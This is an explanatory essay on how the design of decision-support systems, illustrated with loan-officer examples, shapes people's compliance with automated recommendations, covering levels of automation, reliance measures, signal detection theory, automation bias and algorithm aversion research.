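# How the design of a decision-support system affects compliance with automated recommendations

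## What decision-support systems are and what counts as complying

A decision-support system is software that informs, warns, recommends or decides within a task for which a person remains responsible. Pilots, physicians and credit staff use such systems and can follow the output or go against it. Researchers in psychology, economics, medicine and aeronautics have run experiments on this choice for decades. They have found that people sometimes make errors by following a system's output and sometimes reject output that would have helped them. Their behavior depends partly on the person and the task, and partly on the system's design, including how much of the decision it leaves to the person, whether it gives reasons, and when and how it presents its output.

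A loan officer, for example, might review an application from a bakery owner. A statistical model estimates from the owner's records that he has a 12% chance of defaulting, and the lender's policy is to refuse anyone above 10%. (The figures are invented, but the set-up is ordinary.) The lender can show the officer this estimate in at least six ways.

| What reaches the officer | What she sees | Who acts | Who can stop the action |
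|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The 12% estimate, as one line in the applicant's file | The officer | The officer; the system proposes nothing |
| Alert | A warning that the estimate is above the lender's limit | The officer | The officer, who may dismiss the warning |
| Recommendation | "Deny" | The officer | The officer, by deciding otherwise |
| Recommendation with reasons | "Deny", with the facts that weighed most, such as two late payments | The officer | The officer, by deciding otherwise |
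| Pre-filled decision (an adjustable recommendation) | A form with "deny" already selected, which goes out at the end of the day | The system, unless she changes the form | The officer, until the form goes out |
| Decision already taken (delegation) | A record of the refusal, or nothing | The system | Nobody, at the moment of decision |

Adding reasons to a recommendation does not change the officer's powers, but pre-filling the form changes what happens when she does nothing. If she goes home early, the bakery owner is refused when the decision is pre-filled, whereas with a plain recommendation he is still waiting for an answer.

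*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese lender to small business owners that has moved between these designs. Its loan officers assessed applicants themselves from 2016 to 2020. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI system evaluated every application without human intervention. Regulators had capped interest rates, so the model could no longer offset a borrower's risk with a higher rate, and it rejected so many applicants that the business struggled to grow. The company then hired new officers and gave them the final say. Under the new arrangement, the model uses more than 20,000 variables to produce a report with a verdict (approve or deny) and a recommended amount, interest rate and term. The officer reads the report, meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the colleague who handled the application, and decides.

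However, the employee who deals with the applicant need not be the one who decides. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) explain in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* that US loan officers help borrowers with their documents but do not make the final credit decision. An automated underwriting system issues a recommendation based on the guidelines of the government-related mortgage programmes, but lenders do not always follow it, and many apply stricter standards of their own. A lender that refuses an applicant whom the system approved may therefore be following company policy rather than acting on an employee's doubts about the system.

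### The levels-of-automation scheme

The best-known vocabulary for these differences comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). Their paper *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. In lending, the four functions are pulling credit records and accounts, using them to estimate the risk of default, deciding on a verdict and terms, and sending the refusal or releasing the money.

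Parasuraman and colleagues give a ten-level scale for how far a computer goes in choosing an action and carrying it out. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without waiting for the person, and the levels differ in what the person is told afterwards. At level 7 the computer always informs the person, at level 8 only if asked, and at level 9 only if its own rules call for it. At level 10 it acts without involving the person at all.

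The scheme helps clarify what the Chinese lender did in 2023. During its fully automated years, it ran all four functions at a high level of automation. When it brought officers back, it left analysis and most information gathering to the machine, though some information comes from the half-hour meeting. It reduced automation in choosing a verdict to about level 4 and returned the final act to a person. Calling the new arrangement "less automated" is therefore not very informative unless one specifies the function. A lender could collect even more data by machine next year without changing the officer's authority.

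Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes human work rather than just replacing part of it. The officer who once judged only applicants now also judges the model's recommendations about them, which calls for different skills. She has to know something about when the model tends to fail.

But the ten levels do not capture whether a system gives reasons for its recommendation or when the user sees it. A recommendation sits at level 4 with or without reasons, since the computer suggests one option in either case. An officer who studies the file and forms a view before seeing the system's recommendation is also at the same level as an officer who sees the recommendation first, though the two may not behave alike.

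### Compliance, override and reliance

Compliance means acting as the system recommends, whether or not the recommendation is right. If the system recommends denying the bakery owner a loan and the officer refuses him, she has complied. An override is a decision against the recommendation or a change to the system's output. The officer overrides the system if she lends to the bakery owner anyway, or if it recommends lending another applicant 100,000 yuan and she lends 150,000.

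These smaller changes can add up to a large difference. Chen and colleagues analysed loans approved in 2024, for which the model recommended an average of 126,947 yuan at 18.15% interest. The officers granted an average of 161,846 yuan at 14.51% and gave borrowers about eight months longer to repay. An officer at this company could follow the model's recommendation to lend and still change every term of the loan.

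"Compliance" fits some designs better than others. A loan officer who receives only raw data has no recommendation to comply with. An officer who receives an alert complies by responding to it, usually by checking the item that triggered it, and she can still make the loan afterward. If the lender has delegated the decision to the system, the officer has nothing to accept or refuse. The closest equivalent to compliance is then whether she would have delegated the decision herself, given the choice.

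None of this shows whether the officer decided well. Over-reliance means following a wrong recommendation, as when she refuses the bakery owner a loan he would have repaid. Under-reliance means rejecting a right one, as when she lends to him against the recommendation and he defaults. Appropriate reliance means following right recommendations and overriding wrong ones. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress that it requires the person to tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. On their account, someone who accepts everything from an accurate system is merely complying, even though she will get good results.

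Two people can comply with a system equally often but differ greatly in how appropriately they rely on it. Suppose a system gives 100 verdicts, of which 90 are right. An officer who accepts all of them complies 100% of the time and makes 90 correct decisions. A second officer overrides only the ten wrong verdicts and makes 100 correct decisions. A third overrides ten right verdicts and accepts the ten wrong ones, so he makes 80 correct decisions, fewer than if he had accepted every verdict. The second and third officers both have a compliance rate of 90%.

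Chen and colleagues report that the AI had recommended denying 60.9% of the loans that officers approved. This figure excludes the applications that officers refused, so it doesn't show how often they overrode the AI's denials. Suppose a lender's model recommends denying 900 of 1,000 applications. If officers approve 61 of those 900 and 39 of the other 100, the model recommended denying 61% of the approved loans, but the officers overturned only about 7% of its denials. The company in the study had also brought its officers back because the model was turning away too many customers, so a high compliance rate would have meant that the new arrangement was not working.

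It can also be hard to establish whether a recommendation was right. Lenders find out whether approved borrowers repay, but they usually can't tell whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Even for approved loans, Chen and colleagues had to estimate what the company would have earned on the machine's terms. By that estimate, the officers' terms were more profitable than the machine's for 52% of loans but slightly less profitable on average (by about 0.5% of the amount lent), because a minority of the officers' changes did very badly. I would hesitate to call these officers either over-reliant or under-reliant as a group.

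Agreement also doesn't prove influence. If the officer had already decided to refuse the bakery owner before she saw the system's recommendation, her refusal complies with it but was not influenced by it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes this objection to studies that count every accepted recommendation as reliance, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) argues that reliance cannot be inferred when a person's first judgement matches the advice.

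### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

People show automation bias when they rely on a machine's output instead of checking for themselves, and so repeat its errors and omissions. They show algorithm aversion when they reject an algorithm's advice but would accept equally good or worse advice from a human.

Automation bias and algorithm aversion seem to predict opposite behaviour from the same officer. Suppose the system wrongly recommends rejecting the bakery owner. An officer with automation bias refuses him because she has stopped looking at the file. An officer with algorithm aversion lends to him, but she also lends to the next applicant, whom the system was right to reject. Experiments support both tendencies, so a lender who reads about only one could conclude either that its staff rely too much on the system or that they override it too often.

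Automation bias and algorithm aversion conflict less than they seem to, because their definitions use different comparisons. Automation bias compares relying on the machine's output with checking for oneself, while algorithm aversion compares it with taking advice from another human. An officer might prefer a colleague's opinion to a model's, yet still accept the model's recommendations without checking them on a busy afternoon when no colleague is available. Chugunova and Sele (2020), in *We and It*, a review of 118 experimental studies, suggest that authority over the decision explains much of the remaining conflict, because people accept support from a machine, even too readily, but dislike giving up the decision. They add that this hypothesis rests on relatively few studies.

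### Why "type of system" is several features at once

Even if authority matters that much, the six designs in the table are hard to rank by how much compliance each produces, because a type of system combines several features. Suppose a lender replaces its plain recommendations with pre-filled decisions, adds reasons, and shows the result as soon as the loan officer opens the file, and compliance rises from 70% to 85%. The reasons may have persuaded her, she may be leaving the form alone because changing it takes effort, or she may be influenced by seeing the decision before she has formed a view. The lender cannot tell which, because it changed all three features at once.

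People and systems can share authority over a task. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who described the AI help they wanted rarely framed it as a choice between full automation and doing the work themselves. Autonomous execution appeared in 76.8% of the responses about scheduling appointments, yet one participant wanted the AI to find and coordinate times, then ask for approval before confirming any of them. Organisations also divide authority. *Crediting Humans* (2025), on consumer lending, notes that a human in an automated process may be there to correct its recommendations, to help users deal with it, or to take on accountability and liability. An officer who is there mainly to take the blame may have the power to override recommendations even though her employer never expects her to use it.

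Systems that leave the final decision to a person can still differ in when they show their recommendation. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), for example, distinguishes workflows that show the AI recommendation first from those in which the person makes a provisional decision before seeing it. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review of 105 articles, likewise separates what information a system provides from how and when it provides it, and breaks each interaction into small actions such as predicting, displaying evidence, modifying an output and delegating.

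The clearest way to separate the effects of design features is to change one and keep the others the same. Tian Lu, an information systems researcher at Arizona State University, did roughly this in a field experiment with loan evaluators, which he describes in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Some evaluators could see the main signals behind the algorithm's recommendation and others could not. Lu says that seeing the signals did not substantially increase how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but they chose their overrides better because they could spot cases in which its signals contradicted each other. A lender that tracked only compliance would have concluded that the explanations had almost no effect.

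Even a clean comparison of this kind holds only for the setting in which it was run. Lu's evaluators could act on a contradiction when they saw one. An officer who gets the same reasons after the system has sent the refusal may understand the mistake but be unable to prevent it.

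## How compliance is measured

Loan officers' decisions can match a system's recommendations even if the officers never look at them, so the agreement rate alone does not show how often officers follow the system. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) explains that when a person and an adviser decide independently, their agreement rate depends on how accurate each of them is. For example, if an officer judges applicants correctly 75% of the time, a system is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, both will be right in 60% of cases and both wrong in another 5%, so they will agree in 65%. If the lender bought a more accurate system, agreement would rise even if the officer ignored that one too.

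To find out what a recommendation changes, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without it. Experiments differ mainly in whether and how they determine this.

### Recording a first answer or showing the advice at once

In a sequential experiment, participants study a case, give an initial answer, see the advice and then give a final answer. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, with the participant as the judge. The experimenter can compare the two to see whether the participant changed their answer after seeing the advice and whether the change was an improvement. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this kind of design.

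In a concurrent experiment, the participant sees the case and the advice together and decides once. The experimenter learns whether the decision matches the advice, but not what the participant would have decided alone. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) nevertheless base their analysis in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* on this design, because in many real jobs nobody decides independently before seeing the system's output. They also warn that participants who commit to an answer before seeing the advice may cling to that answer.

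Asking participants to answer before they see the recommendation can change the behaviour the experimenter wants to measure. Schoeffer and colleagues re-analysed an experiment by Tejeda and colleagues (2022) in which people classified everyday images. Participants who answered first followed the AI less often than those who saw its answer immediately, and were less accurate. A sequential experiment may therefore understate how often an officer would follow a recommendation that is already on her screen when she opens the file.

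Researchers can also estimate the missing first answers from participants who received no advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond AI advice* for studies in which only some participants received advice. If 40% of participants without advice disagree with the system about an applicant, but only 30% of those with advice do, the advice has reduced disagreement by 10 of a possible 40 percentage points, so the estimated adoption rate is 25%. This works only for groups, because the experimenter cannot tell which individuals changed their minds. If some people move towards the advice and others away from it, the movements cancel out.

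Researchers can also give the same people the same cases twice. Some of Berger and colleagues' data come from 21 endoscopists who diagnosed 504 bowel lesions from video clips, then diagnosed them again at least two weeks later with advice from an AI. This allows each doctor's diagnoses to be compared with and without advice, although some may change only because the doctor is inconsistent from one session to the next.

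*Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) used a shortened sequential design, in which participants saw advice only when it contradicted their first answer. In a pre-study with ten students, nobody had changed an answer that the advice confirmed, so the researchers considered matching advice redundant. But participants in this design learn that any advice they receive will contradict them. In practice, a loan officer also sees when the system agrees with her, which may affect how she treats the next disagreement.

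### Agreement, switching and overriding

The table below shows how an officer might handle 100 applications in a sequential experiment. As before, she is right in 75 of her first answers and the system is right in 80 of its recommendations. (The figures are invented.)

| | System right | System wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her first answer matched the recommendation | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Her first answer differed, and she switched | 8 | 3 | 11 |
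| Her first answer differed, and she kept it | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Her agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the recommendation, is 76%, so her override rate is 24%. Her switch rate, the share of decisions she changed after seeing the advice, is 11% of all 100 applications, or 31% of the 35 on which she and the system initially disagreed.

The choice of denominator matters even more for over-reliance and under-reliance. The officer followed 8 of the system's 20 wrong recommendations, or 40%, but in five of those cases she had made the same mistake before she saw the recommendation. In the 15 cases in which she was right and the system was wrong, she gave up her answer three times, or 20%. She also rejected 12 of the system's 80 right recommendations, or 15%. All 12 were among the 20 cases in which the system was right and her first answer was wrong,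 so she rejected 60% of the recommendations that would have corrected her.

Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies measured reliance over all cases, while another ten counted only cases where either the person's first answer or the advice was right, but not both. Studies of the second kind report two measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after right advice (8 of 20 for this officer, or 40%). Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people keep despite wrong advice (12 of 15, or 80%).

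Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to faked videos. When people first answered wrongly and the AI was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time. When they first answered correctly and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 80% of the time, partly because they resisted advice in general. Cases where only the AI was right made up 21% of the total, and cases where only the person was right made up 13%, so by these averages 100 decisions would include about seven corrections and three new mistakes. Adopting the AI's answer in every disagreement would have produced 21 corrections and 13 new mistakes, a better result overall.

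When the answer is a number, such as the size of a loan, a person can also go part of the way. Weight on advice measures how far she goes:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a loan officer first estimates that she should lend 100,000 yuan, then sees a recommendation of 140,000 and settles on 110,000, she has moved 10,000 of the 40,000 yuan between her estimate and the advice, so her weight on advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely.

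*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, covering advice in general, not only advice from software. Participants moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. Averaging two independent estimates, which means giving the advice a weight of 0.5, usually improves accuracy. By that standard, people tend to give advice too little weight, at least when they have no reason to think it is worse than their own judgement.

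The formula is unreliable when the recommendation is close to the first estimate. If the officer starts at 100,000 yuan, the system recommends 101,000 and she settles on 103,000, her weight on advice is 3, although she has hardly changed her estimate. If the recommendation equals her first estimate, the formula divides by zero. In one of its summaries, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) drops cases in which the two differ by less than five units, then raises negative weights to 0 and lowers weights above 1 to 1. This keeps a few extreme ratios from dominating the average, but it also counts people who moved away from the advice as having ignored it.

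Averages also hide differences between users. A mean weight of 0.25 could mean that everyone moved a quarter of the way toward the advice, or that a quarter of the people fully adopted it and the rest ignored it. A designer would probably want to know which, since users who ignore advice may need different help from those who follow it partway.

### Why equal accuracy can hide different behaviour

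Employers usually care about compliance because they want better decisions, so it is tempting to measure only the decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues show why this is not enough. In a yes-or-no task, each recommendation is either right or wrong, and the person either follows or overrides it. As shares of all cases:

system accuracy = right recommendations followed + right recommendations overridden

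final accuracy = right recommendations followed + wrong recommendations overridden

In the following example of this accounting, a lender tries two interfaces for a system that is right in 80 of 100 cases.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 75 | 65 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 15 | 5 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 5 | 15 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 5 | 15 |
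| Total followed | 90 | 70 |
| Final accuracy | 75 + 5 = 80% | 65 + 15 = 80% |

Officers using either interface are as accurate as the system alone, because they override as many right recommendations as wrong ones. (Subtracting the first equation from the second shows that people improve on a system only if they override more wrong recommendations than right ones.) Officers using interface B catch 15 of the system's 20 errors, compared with five for interface A, but they also reject three times as many right recommendations. If the system's errors are much more expensive than the officers' own, the lender should prefer B. If every override takes an hour of a manager's time, the lender may prefer A.

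Accuracy can also improve when nobody's judgement has. Imagine an officer who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones and overrides some of them at random. Schoeffer and colleagues derive her expected accuracy:

final accuracy = share followed × system accuracy + share overridden × (1 − system accuracy)

Suppose a person must choose between two options using a system that is right 80% of the time, and she cannot tell which of its recommendations are wrong. She will be right in 50% of cases if she follows half of the recommendations, 62% if she follows 70%, 74% if she follows 90%, and 80% if she follows them all. Every ten additional percentage points of compliance add six points of accuracy. Accuracy rises with compliance for any system that is right more than half the time. An experimenter who adds explanations to such a system and sees accuracy rise should therefore check whether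 participants have become better at judging the advice or are just following it more often.

The same formula gives the score expected by chance for each interface. An officer who followed 90 recommendations at random could expect to get 74% right, so officers using interface A do six points better than chance. An officer who followed 70 at random could expect to get 62% right, so officers using interface B do 18 points better.

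Some real participants have done slightly worse than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to follow. Schoeffer and colleagues applied their framework to an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2021), in which the AI was right about 67% of the time. In one condition, participants followed 85.9% of its recommendations and got 61.5% of their decisions right. Following the same share at random would have led to about 62.5% correct decisions.

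In small experiments, people can also appear to improve on the system's accuracy by luck. If a system is right in seven of ten cases and a person picks seven of its recommendations at random to follow, she has an 18% chance of being more accurate than the system.

### Sensitivity and response threshold

Officers using interface B are better than those using interface A at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, but they are also less inclined to follow recommendations in general. Signal detection theory separates this ability from this inclination. Psychologists use the theory to describe how people pick out a signal, such as a faint tone, from background noise. The standard account is Green and Swets (1966). *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people whose job is to detect an AI system's errors.

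The theory assumes that each recommendation strikes the person as more or less sound. Right recommendations seem sounder on average, but the two kinds overlap, so she has to draw a line somewhere and follow whatever lies above it. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines in standard deviations. The response threshold, written c, is where she draws the line. If H is the share of right recommendations she follows and F is the share of wrong ones she follows, then

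d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Someone with a d′ of 0 follows right and wrong recommendations equally often. People with a negative c lean towards accepting recommendations, and people with a positive c lean towards rejecting them.

With interface A, officers follow 75 of 80 right recommendations and 15 of 20 wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.86 and a c of −1.10. With interface B, they follow 65 of 80 and 5 of 20, for a d′ of 1.56 and a c of −0.11. Interface B's officers are far better at spotting errors, but they are no more accurate overall because they are too reluctant to follow a system that is usually right. If they kept the same sensitivity and lowered c to about −0.9, they would follow 76 right recommendations and 11 wrong ones, and their accuracy would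 rise from 80% to 85% despite the extra errors of over-reliance. Berger and colleagues likewise find in their model that a neutral threshold is best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, whereas leaning towards acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate.

The formulas fail if someone follows every right recommendation or none of the wrong ones, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a common correction, which replaces a share of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n and a share of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of trials. For example, 20 out of 20 becomes 0.975. This correction can noticeably affect the result of a short experiment.

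d′ and c also depend on which cases the researcher counts. Berger and colleagues count only those in which the person first disagreed with the AI. On average, people adopted right advice in 34% of these cases and wrong advice in 20%. These rates correspond to a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly 0.6, so people distinguished weakly between right and wrong advice and tended to reject both. In a concurrent experiment, people give no first answer, so the researcher has to count every case, and people's own knowledge of the task inflates d′. For example, an officer who never reads the recommendations but judges 75% of applicants correctly will appear to follow 75% of the right recommendations and 25% of the wrong ones, which gives her a d′ of 1.35.

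The choice of method changes how willing the officer in the first table appears to be to accept recommendations. Her c is −0.39 over all 100 applications, which suggests that she is eager to accept them, but 0.55 over her 35 disagreements, which suggests that she is reluctant.

Researchers can also apply signal detection to the task rather than the advice. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) count a hit when a participant correctly detects a theme in a word puzzle, whatever the AI recommended. They find that recommendations can lower the threshold for saying yes while overall accuracy stays the same. Their d′ measures skill at the puzzles, so it can't be compared with the d′ from Berger and colleagues.

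### Stated trust

Many experimenters also ask participants how much they trust the system. Schoeffer and colleagues distinguish trust, which is an attitude towards the system as a whole that develops over time, from reliance, which is what a person does with a particular recommendation. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do, so trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. A loan officer who distrusts the lender's model may follow it anyway because each override requires a memo. Her colleague may trust the model but still override it for an applicant whose business he knows well.

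Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recorded behaviour and also asked participants about things such as their confidence, trust and mental effort. The reviewers point out that people can report high trust in a system because it agrees with them, which doesn't mean they would notice its mistakes. Questionnaires may help explain why people override a system, but researchers still have to count the overrides to measure compliance.

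### The limits of laboratory studies

Benk and Miller's experiment is fairly typical of the field. They analysed data from 290 people in the UK recruited through an online panel. Each participant looked at 20 sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. GPT-4 generated the AI's outputs in advance, and the researchers adjusted them to be right 70% of the time. Half of the participants finished within 35 minutes.

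In experiments with preset tasks and advice, participants in the same condition see the same advice with the same errors. The researchers also know every correct answer, which they need to calculate over-reliance and sensitivity. But a lender considering a new interface should be careful about applying the results.

Participants in these experiments are rarely professionals. In 20 of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, they were lay people or crowd workers. Such participants may follow wrong advice because they lack the knowledge to spot the error, in which case an experiment would overstate how much trained staff over-rely on advice. But they also have no professional pride to defend and no pressure to get through a caseload, so an experiment could either overstate or understate over-reliance.

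Participants in experiments have little to lose if they make a mistake. Raees and Papangelis note that people are less likely to over-rely on a system when a correct answer is worth the effort of checking. For example, they are less likely to do so when trying to avoid sending their boss an unprofessional email than when judging the mood of a tweet. In contrast to a participant's mistakes, a loan officer's can lose her employer money or put an applicant out of business.

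Seven of the 22 studies simulated the AI, which let the experimenters choose how often the system failed and on which cases. A real model's errors might be concentrated among, say, seasonal businesses, and an officer could learn over several months to watch for them. Few experiments last long enough to observe this, since most measure reliance on isolated decisions.

Finally, tasks with known answers tend to be unusually clear, unlike many loan applications. For one experiment in the collection that Berger and colleagues analysed, researchers chose 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews that people in a pilot study had found unambiguous.

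Some studies do recruit experts. The same collection includes dermatologists and the endoscopists mentioned above, whose diagnoses the researchers could check against laboratory results. But these doctors judged images or clips and could not examine or question a patient.

Because of these differences, it would be unwise to expect a lender's staff to match a figure such as the 34% adoption rate. Comparisons within an experiment are more useful. If two randomly assigned groups see the same cases and advice through different interfaces, any difference in compliance beyond what chance would produce is due to the interface. The size of this effect, and perhaps its direction, could still change with experienced officers and real loans.

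## Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, where pilots had begun to work with computers that monitored the aircraft and proposed actions. An early case was the electronic checklist, which can keep track of items the crew has skipped. US accident investigators had cited improper use of checklists as a factor in several accidents. After running a flight simulation, Mosier, Palmer and Degani warned in *Electronic Checklists* (1992) that electronic checklists may also create new problems.

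*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a simulation in which pilots had to deal with an engine fire. An electronic checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning, although other cockpit indicators contradicted it. Of the pilots who used it, 75% followed the advice, whereas 25% of those with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. The electronic checklist seems to have tripled the error rate, but it does not account for every error, since some pilots chose the wrong engine without it. The comparison covers only a case in which the electronic checklist was wrong, so it cannot show whether pilots are better or worse off with electronic checklists in general.

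### Omission and commission errors

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. The participants were 80 student volunteers in two groups, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). Skitka describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

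Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft lined up with a moving target. At the same time, they had to press a button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 such events over eight sessions of about eight minutes each. Half of the students also had a monitoring aid that announced events and displayed the action to take. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

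An omission error is a failure to act because the system gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of them (3%). A commission error is acting on a wrong instruction. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

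Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about six on the 12 that it did not. If these rates held, an aid would improve the total as long as it failed on fewer than about 20% of events. But that calculation treats every event as equally important, and shutting down the wrong engine could matter more than noticing many gauges on time.

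### Why people stop checking

One explanation is that following a machine saves effort. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), describe automated cues as a shortcut. On this view, a loan officer may accept the system's recommendation on the bakery owner to save the 20 minutes it would take to read his accounts, even if she doesn't think highly of the system.

A rival explanation is that people believe the machine is better than they are. Skitka's results don't fit a simple version of this. The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions, even though they knew that the gauges were perfect and underestimated the aid's reliability. On average, they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%.

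Students who thought that the aid made their responses more accurate committed more errors of both kinds, and those who estimated that it failed more often tended to commit fewer. (Skitka's text reverses the second relationship, linking higher perceived reliability to fewer errors, but the questionnaire measured estimated failures.) These correlations come from a questionnaire that students filled in afterwards, so those who had relied on the aid may have rated it as helpful to justify having done so.

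Effort and belief may matter in different situations. Jovchevski and colleagues describe early experiments by Skitka's group in which all the relevant information was easy to see, and belief in the computer's superiority strongly predicted whether people followed it when that information contradicted it. When information was harder to obtain, belief predicted errors only weakly. An officer who has the bakery's healthy accounts open needs a reason to disregard them, and faith in the model could be that reason. If the accounts are in another system, she may never see them and so need no reason to disregard them.

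Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak when people follow a machine without consulting the contrary evidence, and strong when they follow it despite knowing of that evidence. Their military example is closer to the strong form. In 2003, US Patriot missile crews in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The operators acted on the system's threat classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were incorrect.

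People can also look at contrary evidence without taking it in. The 1998 experiment in airline-style simulators offers limited evidence of this. When pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An employer who asks an officer whether she checked the accounts may therefore get an honest but wrong answer. A designer might help an officer who isn't looking for the accounts by putting them on the same screen as the recommendation, but this would do little for one who reads them and defers to the model anyway.

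A third proposed cause is diffused responsibility. People often make less effort when they share a task with others, which psychologists call social loafing, and they may treat a machine as another member of the team. The students in Skitka's study made more errors if they agreed that the aid had let them off-load responsibility.

Skitka tested the effect of adding a second person in an experiment with 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs as pilot and co-pilot. Participants made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of a possible six of each, and having a co-pilot made no significant difference. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not significantly help either, nor did displaying "Verify" beside each instruction. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 but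 had no effect on omission errors. An instruction from the aid can remind a student of the warning, but there is no such reminder when the aid fails to announce an event.

Making people accountable has had mixed results. In the 1998 experiment, Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may make pilots more careful, but careful pilots may also be more likely to feel accountable.

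The last of the main explanations is divided attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, conclude from earlier experiments that people monitor automation too little when they have other tasks to do by hand. Both experts and novices do this, and simple practice does not correct it. Skitka's students also had a joystick task, but those with the aid did not perform it any better or find the work easier, so there is little sign that they had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2017) that found automation bias in people doing a single task, such as interpreting heart traces.

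*Automation bias*, a systematic review of 74 studies by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), lists influences from the user (such as inexperience and trust in the system), the working conditions (such as workload and time pressure) and the interface. Possible remedies include training, emphasising the user's accountability, showing how confident the system is, and providing information instead of a recommendation. In medical studies that measured how often wrong advice led users to reverse a correct decision, the rate was between 6% and 11%.

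The evidence on what influences reliance on automated recommendations is mixed. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, note that some experiments found more reliance under time pressure and others found less. In their own experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, with a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The countdown did not change how often wrong AI output turned a correct assessment into a wrong one (19 times out of 280 in each condition). But it brought the experts' estimates slightly closer to the AI's, and made their errors larger when they were misled.

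The effect of experience is similarly inconsistent. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, more experienced experts relied less on the AI, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a larger difference among radiologists. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In the 1998 flight experiment, by contrast, more experienced pilots made more omission errors. This may be because radiologists get better at recognising tumours with experience, while pilots learn that the autopilot rarely fails.

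The word "over-reliance" can mislead because people follow wrong recommendations for many reasons. An officer who does so may have trusted the system, been saving time or misread the accounts. Alberdi (2009) argues that the word encourages organisations to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause.

### Aversion after errors, appreciation before them

Participants in these experiments already had a machine to work with. Research on algorithm aversion has often examined the earlier decision of whether to use one at all.

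In *Algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) report five experiments on forecasting. In some, participants used information from business students' applications to predict how well the students would do. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how accurate they were. Others saw a human's forecasts, usually their own, and the rest saw both or neither. All participants then chose whether the model's or the human's future forecasts would determine their bonus.

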